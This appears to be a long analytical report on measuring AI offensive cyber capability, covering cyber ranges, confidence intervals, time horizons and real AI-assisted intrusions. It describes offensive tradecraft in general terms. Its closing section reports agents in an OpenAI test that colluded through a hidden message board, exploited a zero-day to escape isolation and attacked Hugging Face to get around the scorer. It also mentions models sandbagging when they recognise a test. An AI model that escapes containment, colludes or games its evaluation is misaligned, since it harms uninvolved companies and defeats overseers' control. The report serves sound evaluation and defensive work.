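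*AgentCyberRange* comes closest to testing a whole operation. Of its 156 internal machines, 43 are on a route through one of the networks and 113 are decoys, so a model must work out which machines are worth attacking. An automatic check looks for a marker that the model must leave on each machine it takes over, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own report of what it did. A separate set of tasks covers attacks on 15 real web applications.

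Testing the agents on whole networks revealed failings that isolated tasks would have missed. In one failed attempt, the agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next machine. They also wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness, and repeatedly set off decoy services that would have warned a real defender. But the score counts machines taken, so setting off decoys doesn't directly lower it. The two-hour limit also leaves no time for a slow, patient intrusion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover phishing, attacks on Windows domains, misuse of cloud accounts or tampering with suppliers, all of which state groups could use.

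| Line | Google DeepMind | OCCULT | *AgentCyberRange* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen defended target | Parts of an attack, in separate challenges | Attacks in a simulated network | Whole networks, some with defences, but the goal is to take as many machines as possible |
| Sustained access | Related skills, in short challenges | Not among the examples its designers give | Restarts in one network, with a two-hour limit |
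| Concealment | Challenges in avoiding detection and attribution | How visible the model is to defenders | Alarms and decoys, but not in the score |
| Custom tools | Challenges in writing malicious software and exploiting flaws | Mostly the use of existing tools | Models can write their own attacks, including on unpublished flaws |
| Response to discovery | Some challenges in adapting | Adaptation over time, not specifically after discovery | A simulated defender reacts in some networks, but nobody scores the model's response |

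None of the three measures how often a system achieves all five features in the same run.

### How results go wrong

Builders who plant a route through a network may accidentally give it away, for example by leaving one outdated program among 50 fully updated machines. To check for this, evaluators can ask an experienced attacker to look over the network and guess where the route is. If the attacker guesses correctly within an hour, the route is too obvious. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no intentionally planted route. This avoids the problem, but nobody knows beforehand whether such a network can be beaten, so if every model fails, the task may have been impossible.

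A model may also have memorised the solution. *AgentCyberRange* is public, so other researchers can check the results, but future models may train on it. Google DeepMind's 50 challenges were private, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used some undisclosed networks. Secrecy may not last, because a developer that runs the test will probably keep records of it. Evaluators can test for memorisation by changing the names, addresses and passwords and moving the weaknesses to other machines. If a model succeeds in 90% of runs on the original network but only 40% on an equally difficult altered one, the lower figure is the better guide to its ability.

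Weak elicitation probably lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. The model could use only 30 commands per challenge and often failed because of simple typing errors that better software around it might have caught. To check for this, a separate team could try to improve the model's results after the evaluators think they have finished. If the new team raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, the original score mainly reflected the evaluators' effort.

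Models that recognise a test may also do worse on purpose, behave better than they otherwise would, or behave more recklessly if they conclude that nothing around them is real. This complicates the discovery test, because telling the model that the defenders' actions are part of an exercise also tells it that it is being tested. Evaluators can run the test with and without that statement, compare the results, and read the model's notes for signs that it suspected a test. If the results differ greatly, neither score is a safe guide to the model's behaviour in real use.

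Human comparisons are misleading when the people come from the wrong population. Winners of hacking contests are good at solving puzzles quickly, but may never have spent three months hiding in a network. Students are cheap to hire and easy to find, but beating them shows very little about state hackers. Rodriguez and colleagues sensibly chose Google's experts to make their estimates comparable, but those experts are also an unusual standard, and an ordinary professional might take much longer than estimated. The best comparison for a state-level claim would be people who used to do this work for a government. Few are available, and secrecy rules may limit what they can use or say. Evaluators who can't recruit such people should name the group they did recruit and limit the claim to it.

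### Keeping the test away from real systems

A model that pursues a goal persistently may attack any machine it can reach, including those outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Testers therefore need to isolate the test from outside systems, even if the model behaved well in earlier runs, to protect people who never agreed to take part.

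The network should have no connection to the internet or to the evaluators' other systems, and should contain no real passwords or personal data. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the link to it needs tight control because it could be a way out of the test network. People outside the test should watch what the model does and be able to stop it immediately. AISI ran its December test offline and monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

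In AISI's test, a mistake in the router setup let the models go further inside the simulation than planned. A similar mistake at the outer boundary could let a model out. A separate team should therefore try to break out of the simulation before the model is given access, and again after every change to the network.

Isolation makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up online. Evaluators can partly make up for this by providing a saved copy of public websites and a simulated internet that includes the company's suppliers. A model may still do somewhat worse than it would with a real connection, and evaluators should mention this in their report.

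## Reading the results of laboratory tests

People who claim that an AI system can hack like a state will probably cite AISI's Zero Energy test, published on 1 December 2026, more often than any other result. It includes a perfect score and a long list of caveats, so quoting only the score can make the models sound unstoppable, and quoting only the caveats can make them sound harmless.

### The network and the goal

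Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, much like the ship-engine company. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

The network runs on three separate installations of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores an organisation's accounts and controls what each one can use. The installations serve general business, network management and research, and an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off ordinary computers. Signing or encryption protects the traffic between machines, and endpoint protection monitors for malicious programs.

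Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many public hacking tools. The computer was connected to the network but had no login for it. The model had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the built-in administrator's password at the research installation, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. Help Net Security reports that AISI told the models only this goal.

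AISI planted no route to the goal, so nobody knew beforehand whether a model could reach it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, the NCSC's review found no complete route. This makes it unlikely that the builders left an obvious route, but it doesn't show that skilled people would have failed, because reviewing a design is much less demanding than trying to break into the finished network.

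### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Both Astra models solved every run they completed, so we can judge which is better by time and cost but not by success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's time and cost about 39% as much.

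The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that was the fastest of its 12 runs. The median run took nearly three times as long. An attacker could get close to the faster time by starting 12 copies at once and stopping the rest when one succeeds. At about $11 an hour per copy, that would cost roughly $700. On a network with a security team, though, 12 copies would produce about 12 times as much detectable activity.

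AISI says the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier ranges. The runs also used a lot of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget. The prediction failed the first time AISI used the range, which suggests that even specialists are poor judges of how long a test will remain unsolved. But AISI made the prediction about the network it planned to build, and the network the models faced was somewhat easier.

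### Weighing the limitations

The most serious limitation for a comparison with state hackers is that nobody was defending the network. Endpoint protection could block a tool automatically, but nobody read its alerts, so a model that triggered 500 alerts could score as well as one that triggered none. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks such attacks would be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

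Defenders might not have long to respond. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median run began at six o'clock on a Friday evening, it would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. GPT-6 Astra's would finish early on Sunday afternoon. Security staff who work office hours would return on Monday to find that an intruder had controlled their company's research machines for most of the weekend, but analysts on duty overnight might notice the intruder within minutes, as one AI defender in *Synthetic APTs* did. The test therefore doesn't show whether a security team would have changed the result completely or hardly at all.

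Some Windows protections were off. The most relevant was Credential Guard, which didn't work well on the simulated machines. It keeps login secrets in a part of a machine's memory that even an administrator can't normally read. Without it, an intruder who takes over a machine can more easily steal the login details of other people who have used that machine. But Credential Guard doesn't protect the central database of accounts, where Windows keeps the hash that the models had to obtain. Switching it on might have made the earlier steps harder, but not the last one.

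The machines also lacked security updates issued since the start of September, so they were about ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real companies are as far behind, but a target that interests a state may well be more up to date. The missing updates probably had a limited effect on the results, because the models had no internet access and could exploit a flaw fixed after August only if they remembered it from training or found it themselves.

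The router mistake matters more because it let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services, including the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model can break into a well-defended company's network from outside.

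The models beat a hardened network with an important hole in it, a badly configured router. A claim about hardened networks in general needs evidence from one without such a hole. Still, real networks have badly configured routers too, hackers succeed by exploiting other people's mistakes, and using this one took some skill. The mistake also doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time, so the rest of the network must have been difficult.

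The goal was also narrow. An administrator can open most of the files in that part of the network, but someone who wanted the engine designs would still have to find them and copy them out. Copying files may be technically easier than anything the models had already done, but doing it without being detected is a separate skill that nobody tested.

Finally, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the public versions might refuse the task. Haigh expects openly available models to have comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI has found them four to six months behind the leading ones. But AISI warned in its trends report that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by models such as Claude Mythos Preview. The 2027 forecast is plausible, but it depends on open models making similar jumps.

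### Why AISI and the NCSC can both be right

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. The NCSC said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Readers could easily take AISI's statement as a warning that the tests understate the models' abilities, and the NCSC's as reassurance that the tests overstate them.

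Zero Energy sets a minimum for how well the models can break through security controls, and they might achieve much more with better tools. It sets no minimum for how well they can evade a security team, because no team was watching during the test.

Even for breaking through controls, the result is a "floor" for what the models can do only on the network as it was that week. AISI is right that the models might do better with more help, but the wrongly configured router, the missing Windows protections and the old updates all made the task easier. On a corrected network, the models might score below 12 out of 12.

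In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the companion post to AISI's results, Haigh wrote that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

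That is a serious warning, but mainly about opportunistic attacks, because a model that can get into some share of targets may not be able to get into the one company a state wants.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known earlier range is The Last Ones, the 32-step network that AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

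| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Hardened |
| Route to the goal | A planted chain of 32 steps | None planted |
| Goal | Steal data from a protected internal database | Recover one administrator's password hash |
| Security software | None | Automated endpoint protection |
| Security team | None | None |

Zero Energy is clearly the harder network, but its goal is further from what a spy would want. A model that finishes it has obtained the means to steal something but, unlike one that finishes The Last Ones, has not yet stolen anything. Both results are therefore useful for assessing espionage.

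The two ranges are easy to confuse. Mathur calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", but AISI used that description for The Last Ones. A reader who relied on Mathur's description would badly underrate the December result.

The two tests are also scored differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps of The Last Ones as grouped into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish can still earn partial credit. This makes the range better at showing gradual progress. The Zero Energy results show only whether a model recovered the hash, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or never got started.

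After the April test, AISI said it wanted to simulate hardened networks with real-time responses to incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Zero Energy adds the hardening and some defensive tools but still has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on industrial systems. It is more relevant to sabotage, such as shutting down a water plant, than to the theft of engine designs. Neither of the other ranges can replace it, because a model may be excellent at moving between Windows machines and still not understand the industrial equipment it reaches. An attacker would need that understanding to repeat something like Stuxnet. A strong result on Cooling Tower would also not show whether a model could handle a hardened company network.

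### What a few runs can show

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators usually run them only 10 or 12 times. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with the results.

The exact interval is simple to calculate for a perfect score, such as 12 out of 12. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row is p¹². The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%, or 0.025^(1/12), which is about 74%. For a mixed result such as three out of ten, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have that chance.

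| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

A model with a true success rate of 80% would still get 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time. To raise the lower end of the interval to 95%, AISI would need 72 successes without a failure. Evaluators who care only about the lower end sometimes put the whole 5% chance of error there, which raises the lower end for 12 out of 12 from 74% to 78%. A report should say which method it uses.

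The first two rows apply to The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts in April. The website Tech Jacks Solutions later reported about six in ten but said it could not confirm the figure. If that figure is right, the success rate doubled. The model may well have improved, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence that it did. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and a rise at least this large would happen by chance nearly one time in five even if the model's true success rate hadn't changed.

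The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is much more convincing. Suppose Sol had only three attempts and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. If three of their 15 combined runs failed, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455. With more attempts, the chance would be even smaller. Sol could still solve the range sometimes, because three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 71%, and 12 failures in 12 attempts with one as high as 26%. A report that a model "failed every time" should therefore include the number of attempts.

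AISI also had to decide how to treat GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run. Counting it as a failure would have made the result 11 out of 12, with an interval from 62% to almost 100%. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, and giving both figures lets readers check that.

The intervals describe how often a model would succeed if AISI ran the same test again. They don't cover other hardened networks, because all the runs took place on one. If each network counts as a single observation, GPT-6.2 Astra has one success in one attempt, and the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even that understates the uncertainty, because it treats the network as a random pick from all hardened networks. Running the model three times on each of ten different networks would reduce the uncertainty far more than running it another 100 times on Zero Energy.

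### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on more varied tasks. The model averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench's whole-attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol can average 27% and still fail completely on Zero Energy, because the average covers tasks of different difficulty and Zero Energy may be harder than the scenarios Sol can manage. GPT-6 Astra's 59% is more surprising, given its perfect score on AISI's hardest network. Either some of Irregular's scenarios were harder for Astra than that network, or the two testers' software and budgets affected the model differently. Either way, 11 out of 11 on one network evidently doesn't mean that Astra succeeds at almost everything of this kind.

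An average of 59% also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra has a fair chance on every scenario or always fails some of them. The difference matters to a state that needs to get into one particular company, because trying again doesn't help if the model always fails against that target. A table of results for each scenario would show which is true without revealing how any attack worked.

Counts from different sets of scenarios can also be misleading. Suppose one model completes three of 13 scenarios and another completes nine of ten in a different set. The exact confidence intervals are 5% to 54% and 55% to nearly 100%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second set may be easier. Confidence intervals account for luck within a set of tasks, not for differences in difficulty between sets. Only testing both models on the same scenarios would show which is better.

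### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks in a single number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators usually estimate the expert time for each task, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50% at four hours, the model's 50% horizon is four hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, which may be ten minutes or two days.

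Progress is then measured by the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. AISI found that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 5.3 for five months.

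Errors in the estimates of expert time affect the horizon and the doubling time differently. If AISI's experts overestimate the time for every task by a factor of two, the horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate only the longest tasks, recent models will appear to have improved faster than they did. The second kind of error is a concern because long tasks are the hardest to estimate and fewer people have done them.

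Long tasks are also slow to build. Zero Energy took five months, about as long as the horizon takes to double at the February rate. By the time a range of that size is ready, the best models may be able to handle tasks twice as long as they could when building began. AISI reported the first success on The Last Ones and, less than eight months later, reported that its hardest range had been beaten.

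A naive extrapolation of the trend to state operations implies that a model with a 20-hour horizon today would match an OC3 team within a few years. Ten professionals working for three months put in about 5,000 hours, which is about eight doublings from 20 hours. Eight doublings would take a little over five years if the horizon doubles every eight months, or 40 months if it doubles every five.

The sum is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because expert hours measure only labour and an espionage operation also has to keep its access for months. An intruder who keeps access to the engine company for 180 days may work for only 40 hours in that time and spend the rest waiting. A model with a 40-hour horizon can do that amount of work in one continuous task, but this doesn't show whether it would still have access in the sixth month.

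Mistakes also matter more when there are defenders. Suppose the 40 hours consist of 80 half-hour jobs, and the model does each correctly 99% of the time. In an unopposed test, it can spend another half-hour redoing a failed job, so it will almost certainly finish. If any failure would reveal it to the defenders, it completes all 80 jobs undetected only 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰). At 98% per job, the figure falls to 20%. Two models with nearly identical time horizons could therefore differ greatly in how often they complete an intrusion undetected.

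The 5,000-hour figure is also misleading because a team of ten divides its work into many shorter tasks, some of which a model with a modest time horizon could already do. A long horizon may be unnecessary for much of the labour, yet still not be enough for the operation as a whole. Time horizons are good evidence of how quickly models are improving at cyber work, but poor evidence of how close they are to maintaining access while defenders try to remove them.

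### The capability profile for Zero Energy

The grades below use only the Zero Energy results and apply to both Astra models.

| Line | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defended target | Partly shown | The models beat strong controls on a network that AISI had chosen, but began further inside than intended and faced no security team |
| Sustained access | Not tested | Each run ended when the model recovered the hash |
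| Concealment | Not tested | Nobody was watching, and alerts cost the models nothing |
| Custom tools | Shown | The models built or repaired tools to attack hardened services, without human help |
| Response to discovery | Not tested | Nobody discovered or opposed them |

The custom tools grade is the most debatable. AISI didn't run the models with only public tools, which would have been the clearest way to check whether they needed to write their own. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same collection of public tools and never succeeded, which suggests that those tools were not enough by themselves. The models may have found zero-days in Zero Energy, but the grade doesn't mean that they did, because the line requires a zero-day only where nothing simpler works.

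The first line seems to fall between "not tested" and "shown". The models had to get from a position without any login to control of the research installation, but the network had no staff, so "shown" would be too generous. A stricter grader could still mark the line "not tested" because the models didn't have to get in from outside.

Two notes go with the profile: the target was a small, hardened company network with no cloud services and nobody defending it, and the AI worked alone toward a goal that people had set. AISI's planned test from outside the network could raise the profile's first grade. Testing the three untested lines would require runs that continue for weeks after the model has the administrator's password, and a security team that responds.

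## Judging claims based on real attacks

Real attackers face the security teams that laboratory tests mostly leave out, so reports of their attacks could fill in the lines of the profile that Zero Energy left untested. But nobody designs a real attack to answer a question about AI, and the people who describe one usually saw only part of it. Five questions help to establish what such a report can support:

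1. Who reports the attack, and what could they see?
2. What did the AI do, and what did people do?
3. Which lines of the capability profile did anyone observe?
4. What would have happened without the AI?
5. Which failed or undetected operations are missing from view?

The order of the questions matters because a weak answer to an early one limits the answers to later ones. For example, if the only source is a company that saw requests to its model but not the victim's network, the company can't establish how long the intruder stayed.

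| Who reports | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's developer | Every request to its own model, including those for attacks that failed | Doesn't see work that attackers do by hand or with other models |
| The victim | Traces on its own machines | Can't easily tell whether a person or an AI chose each step |
| A security company or government agency | Traces from many victims, and sometimes the attackers' own servers | Sees only intrusions that somebody noticed |
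| Unnamed officials, through journalists | Perhaps intelligence that their agencies won't publish | Readers can't check it |

Asking what would have happened without the AI matters most when a state is involved. If a skilled group uses AI in an intrusion it could have carried out anyway, the intrusion mostly reflects the group's ability and is poor evidence of the AI's. Nobody can rerun the attack without the AI, so the best substitute is usually to compare it with what the same group achieved before it had AI.

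### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who used the agent to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and who broke into a small number of them. Anthropic is highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

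Claude surveyed the targets' systems, wrote attack code, collected passwords, created backdoors and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. If each target counts as a campaign, people stepped in perhaps 120 to 180 times in total, so the operation that Anthropic calls "AI-orchestrated" still involved a good deal of human judgement.

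If Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and staff time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because somebody had to check Claude's output, which sometimes included invented passwords or claims to have found secrets that were actually public. Running more campaigns also doesn't mean the group could break into harder targets. A state group that relied mostly on public tools could probably have broken into a few of these 30 organisations without AI, only more slowly.

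When the announcement came out, security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so defenders couldn't check its account against their own logs. Some doubted that a model with such obvious faults could have carried out most of the campaign. Others thought it unremarkable because its tools and methods were ordinary, and noted that Anthropic gains from publicity about how powerful its model is.

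The objection about ordinary methods has received the clearest reply. In a later analysis of how attackers use AI, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score, 100, even though it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. Anthropic's reason was that an AI agent linked the techniques together, which MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for. This fairly answers anyone who judges an attack by counting techniques. But it supports a claim about automation, and a critic can accept that claim and still deny that the intrusions were of high quality.

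The complaint about missing indicators is harder to answer, because Anthropic was the only source for nearly everything in the account. A day after publication, the company corrected its statement that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" to say that it had made thousands in total, often several per second. The error doesn't cast much doubt on the campaign, but readers outside the company had no data to check either figure. As for Anthropic's motives, such a story brings a company attention, but also requires it to admit that attackers manipulated its product and used it to spy.

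### Lone operators and a Russia-linked campaign

*Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) summarises Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The headline has a basis in the report, where Anthropic writes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that the two now differ mainly in intent.

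Anthropic's main examples are a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), a loose group of criminals and a state espionage operator. Only the hacktivist was clearly one person working alone, so the claim in the headline depends heavily on that case.

The hacktivist, a French speaker, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 and stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used it against at least four of the targets. The hacktivist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the hacktivist back in.

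It is alarming that one person could do all this in a few months. Anthropic's claim about labour seems right, since the same work would once have taken a team. But a state service that needed to get into one particular organisation out of the 42 would have failed about two times in three, and the ways in that Anthropic describes, such as an exposed search page, don't suggest that the victims were hard targets. Calling the attacks "state-level" treats evidence of how much work one person can do as evidence of which targets that person can reach.

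The criminals, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, are further from the standard. ShinyHunters is known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. But one of the affiliates exposed the address of the server behind the operation and several of its access codes, which a careful spy would try hard to avoid.

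The most relevant case is the espionage operator that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic finds its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, the group from Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and drone makers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied email from at least eight organisations and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system.

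GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for use. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access automatically. People still chose each target, and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

When defenders added a new signature to a security product, attackers used to lose time because a programmer had to rewrite the tool. Anthropic argues that automatic rebuilding shifts the burden back to defenders, though it limits the claim to "static" detection, which recognises the program itself. A rebuilt program still has to contact its controllers and use stolen accounts, so defenders who watch for odd behaviour keep much of their advantage.

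A security product can also recognise a program without the defender discovering the intrusion. Suppose the ship-engine company's security software removes a hostile program from one laptop. If nobody follows this up, the attacker can install a rebuilt version and carry on. If the security team instead replaces the laptop, changes the passwords and searches the rest of the network, a rebuilt program solves only a small part of the attacker's problem.

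This group would have been dangerous without AI. American officials blamed the same Russian service for the SolarWinds operation of 2020, years before such agents existed. AI probably helped the group, which was already operating at state level, pursue more victims with fewer people. The size of this uplift is unclear because Anthropic has no similar group without AI to compare it with.

The cases may also understate what newer models could do for attackers, because Anthropic found no use of its most capable models (Fable or Mythos-class) in any of these intrusions. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so an equally skilled group that ran an open model on its own machines would not appear in the report.

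### ARTEX and the autumn breaches

ARTEX, the free hacking tool that appeared in July 2026, provides evidence from many attackers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI's alert of 13 November described campaigns using it against organisations around the world since at least August. The operator sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Some of the fastest intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so that time shouldn't be taken as typical.

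The FBI also had information that victims don't, because it examined consoles that attackers were using to run the tool. It found that the operators mostly connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models. The attacks therefore show that attackers can cause a lot of harm without the best models, and that a company like Anthropic can't stop such campaigns by closing accounts, but they aren't evidence of what the best models could do.

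Two widely repeated numbers make ARTEX sound more successful than the evidence supports. Researchers had found more than 1,600 consoles exposed to the internet by early November, according to iAfrica. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, a Vietnamese report, says the security company Censys counted 1,465 servers that belonged to only about 815 separate installations, some of which may serve legitimate research. The number of exposed consoles is therefore not the number of attackers. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that Censys also found other tools common in attacks running on roughly 10% of the exposed installations. These counts miss careful operators, who don't leave their consoles exposed, and the FBI thinks the real number of installations is higher.

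The other number comes from an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American software company. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. iAfrica describes the same number as attempts and says the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 successful break-ins. If iAfrica is right, about 7% of the attempts are known to have worked.

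State-linked groups and criminals have used ARTEX in much the same way, so finding it in a network is poor evidence of who the intruder is. The tool also enables few new kinds of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as saying that such attacks had been possible in theory and that attackers now carry them out at scale. Without ARTEX, a state group could probably have broken into many of the same systems, but it might not have bothered with the less valuable ones.

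The autumn breaches of government bodies attracted the most attention, and press accounts of them mix official statements with claims from unnamed sources. In Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirms an attack that misused a publicly available AI tool but refuses to say which tool or who was responsible. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* quotes Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, and the government's Office of the Chief Information Officer. Reports of the US breaches rest mainly on officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* and The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* relay that newspaper's account.

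| Victim | Officials confirmed | Press reports add | Nobody has publicly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | An "AI generated" campaign, detected on 22 October; several applications taken offline as a precaution | The tool was ARTEX; the attack lasted at least ten days and affected staff payroll and expenses systems | Who did it; whether it had ended by 19 November |
| Canada | A breach of the online system for export controls; officials believe that attackers used AI-enabled tools | Comparisons with ARTEX attacks elsewhere | Which tool; who did it |
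| US agencies | Very little: the CIA, the FBI and CISA declined to comment or didn't respond | China-linked hackers are the suspects; ARTEX played a part in breaches of FBI and Agriculture Department systems; a CIA system that was breached held nothing classified | Whether the hackers took anything sensitive; any official attribution |

The FBI's alert didn't connect ARTEX to the breaches of American agencies or blame China for them, and China denies involvement. Microsoft has tied ARTEX to groups aligned with the Chinese state, but that doesn't establish that any of those groups carried out these intrusions. Readers could easily combine the FBI's alert with Microsoft's finding and wrongly conclude that the US government had confirmed a Chinese AI attack on the CIA.

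The anonymous officials may well be right, but their account wouldn't show that the attackers worked at the level of a good state service. An intelligence service can probe many government systems, find one left unsecured and take whatever data it holds. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* relays the Times' caution that it is unclear whether China's activity differed from the opportunistic probing in earlier ARTEX campaigns.

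The disruption in Brussels is also ambiguous, because at least some of it came from the Commission's own decision to take applications offline. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that some of the EU's digital tools were still offline almost a month after the attack was discovered. This would be valuable evidence about how AI-run attacks respond to discovery if the intruders were fighting to stay in during that time, but not if staff were just being careful about restoring systems.

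### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, though no one had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attackers in far more detail than outsiders usually get. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could read the agents' actions and reasoning.

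The test had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had created and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

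Their coordination was impressive. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores to learn something for the group. The agents also exploited a zero-day. Fortune (2026) reports that it was in Artifactory, a product OpenAI used to supply software to the agents, and that it gave them internet access. The product's maker has since fixed it.

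Their judgement was much worse. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They didn't use these answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked a real company largely to get around this check, which, according to METR, OpenAI hadn't built.

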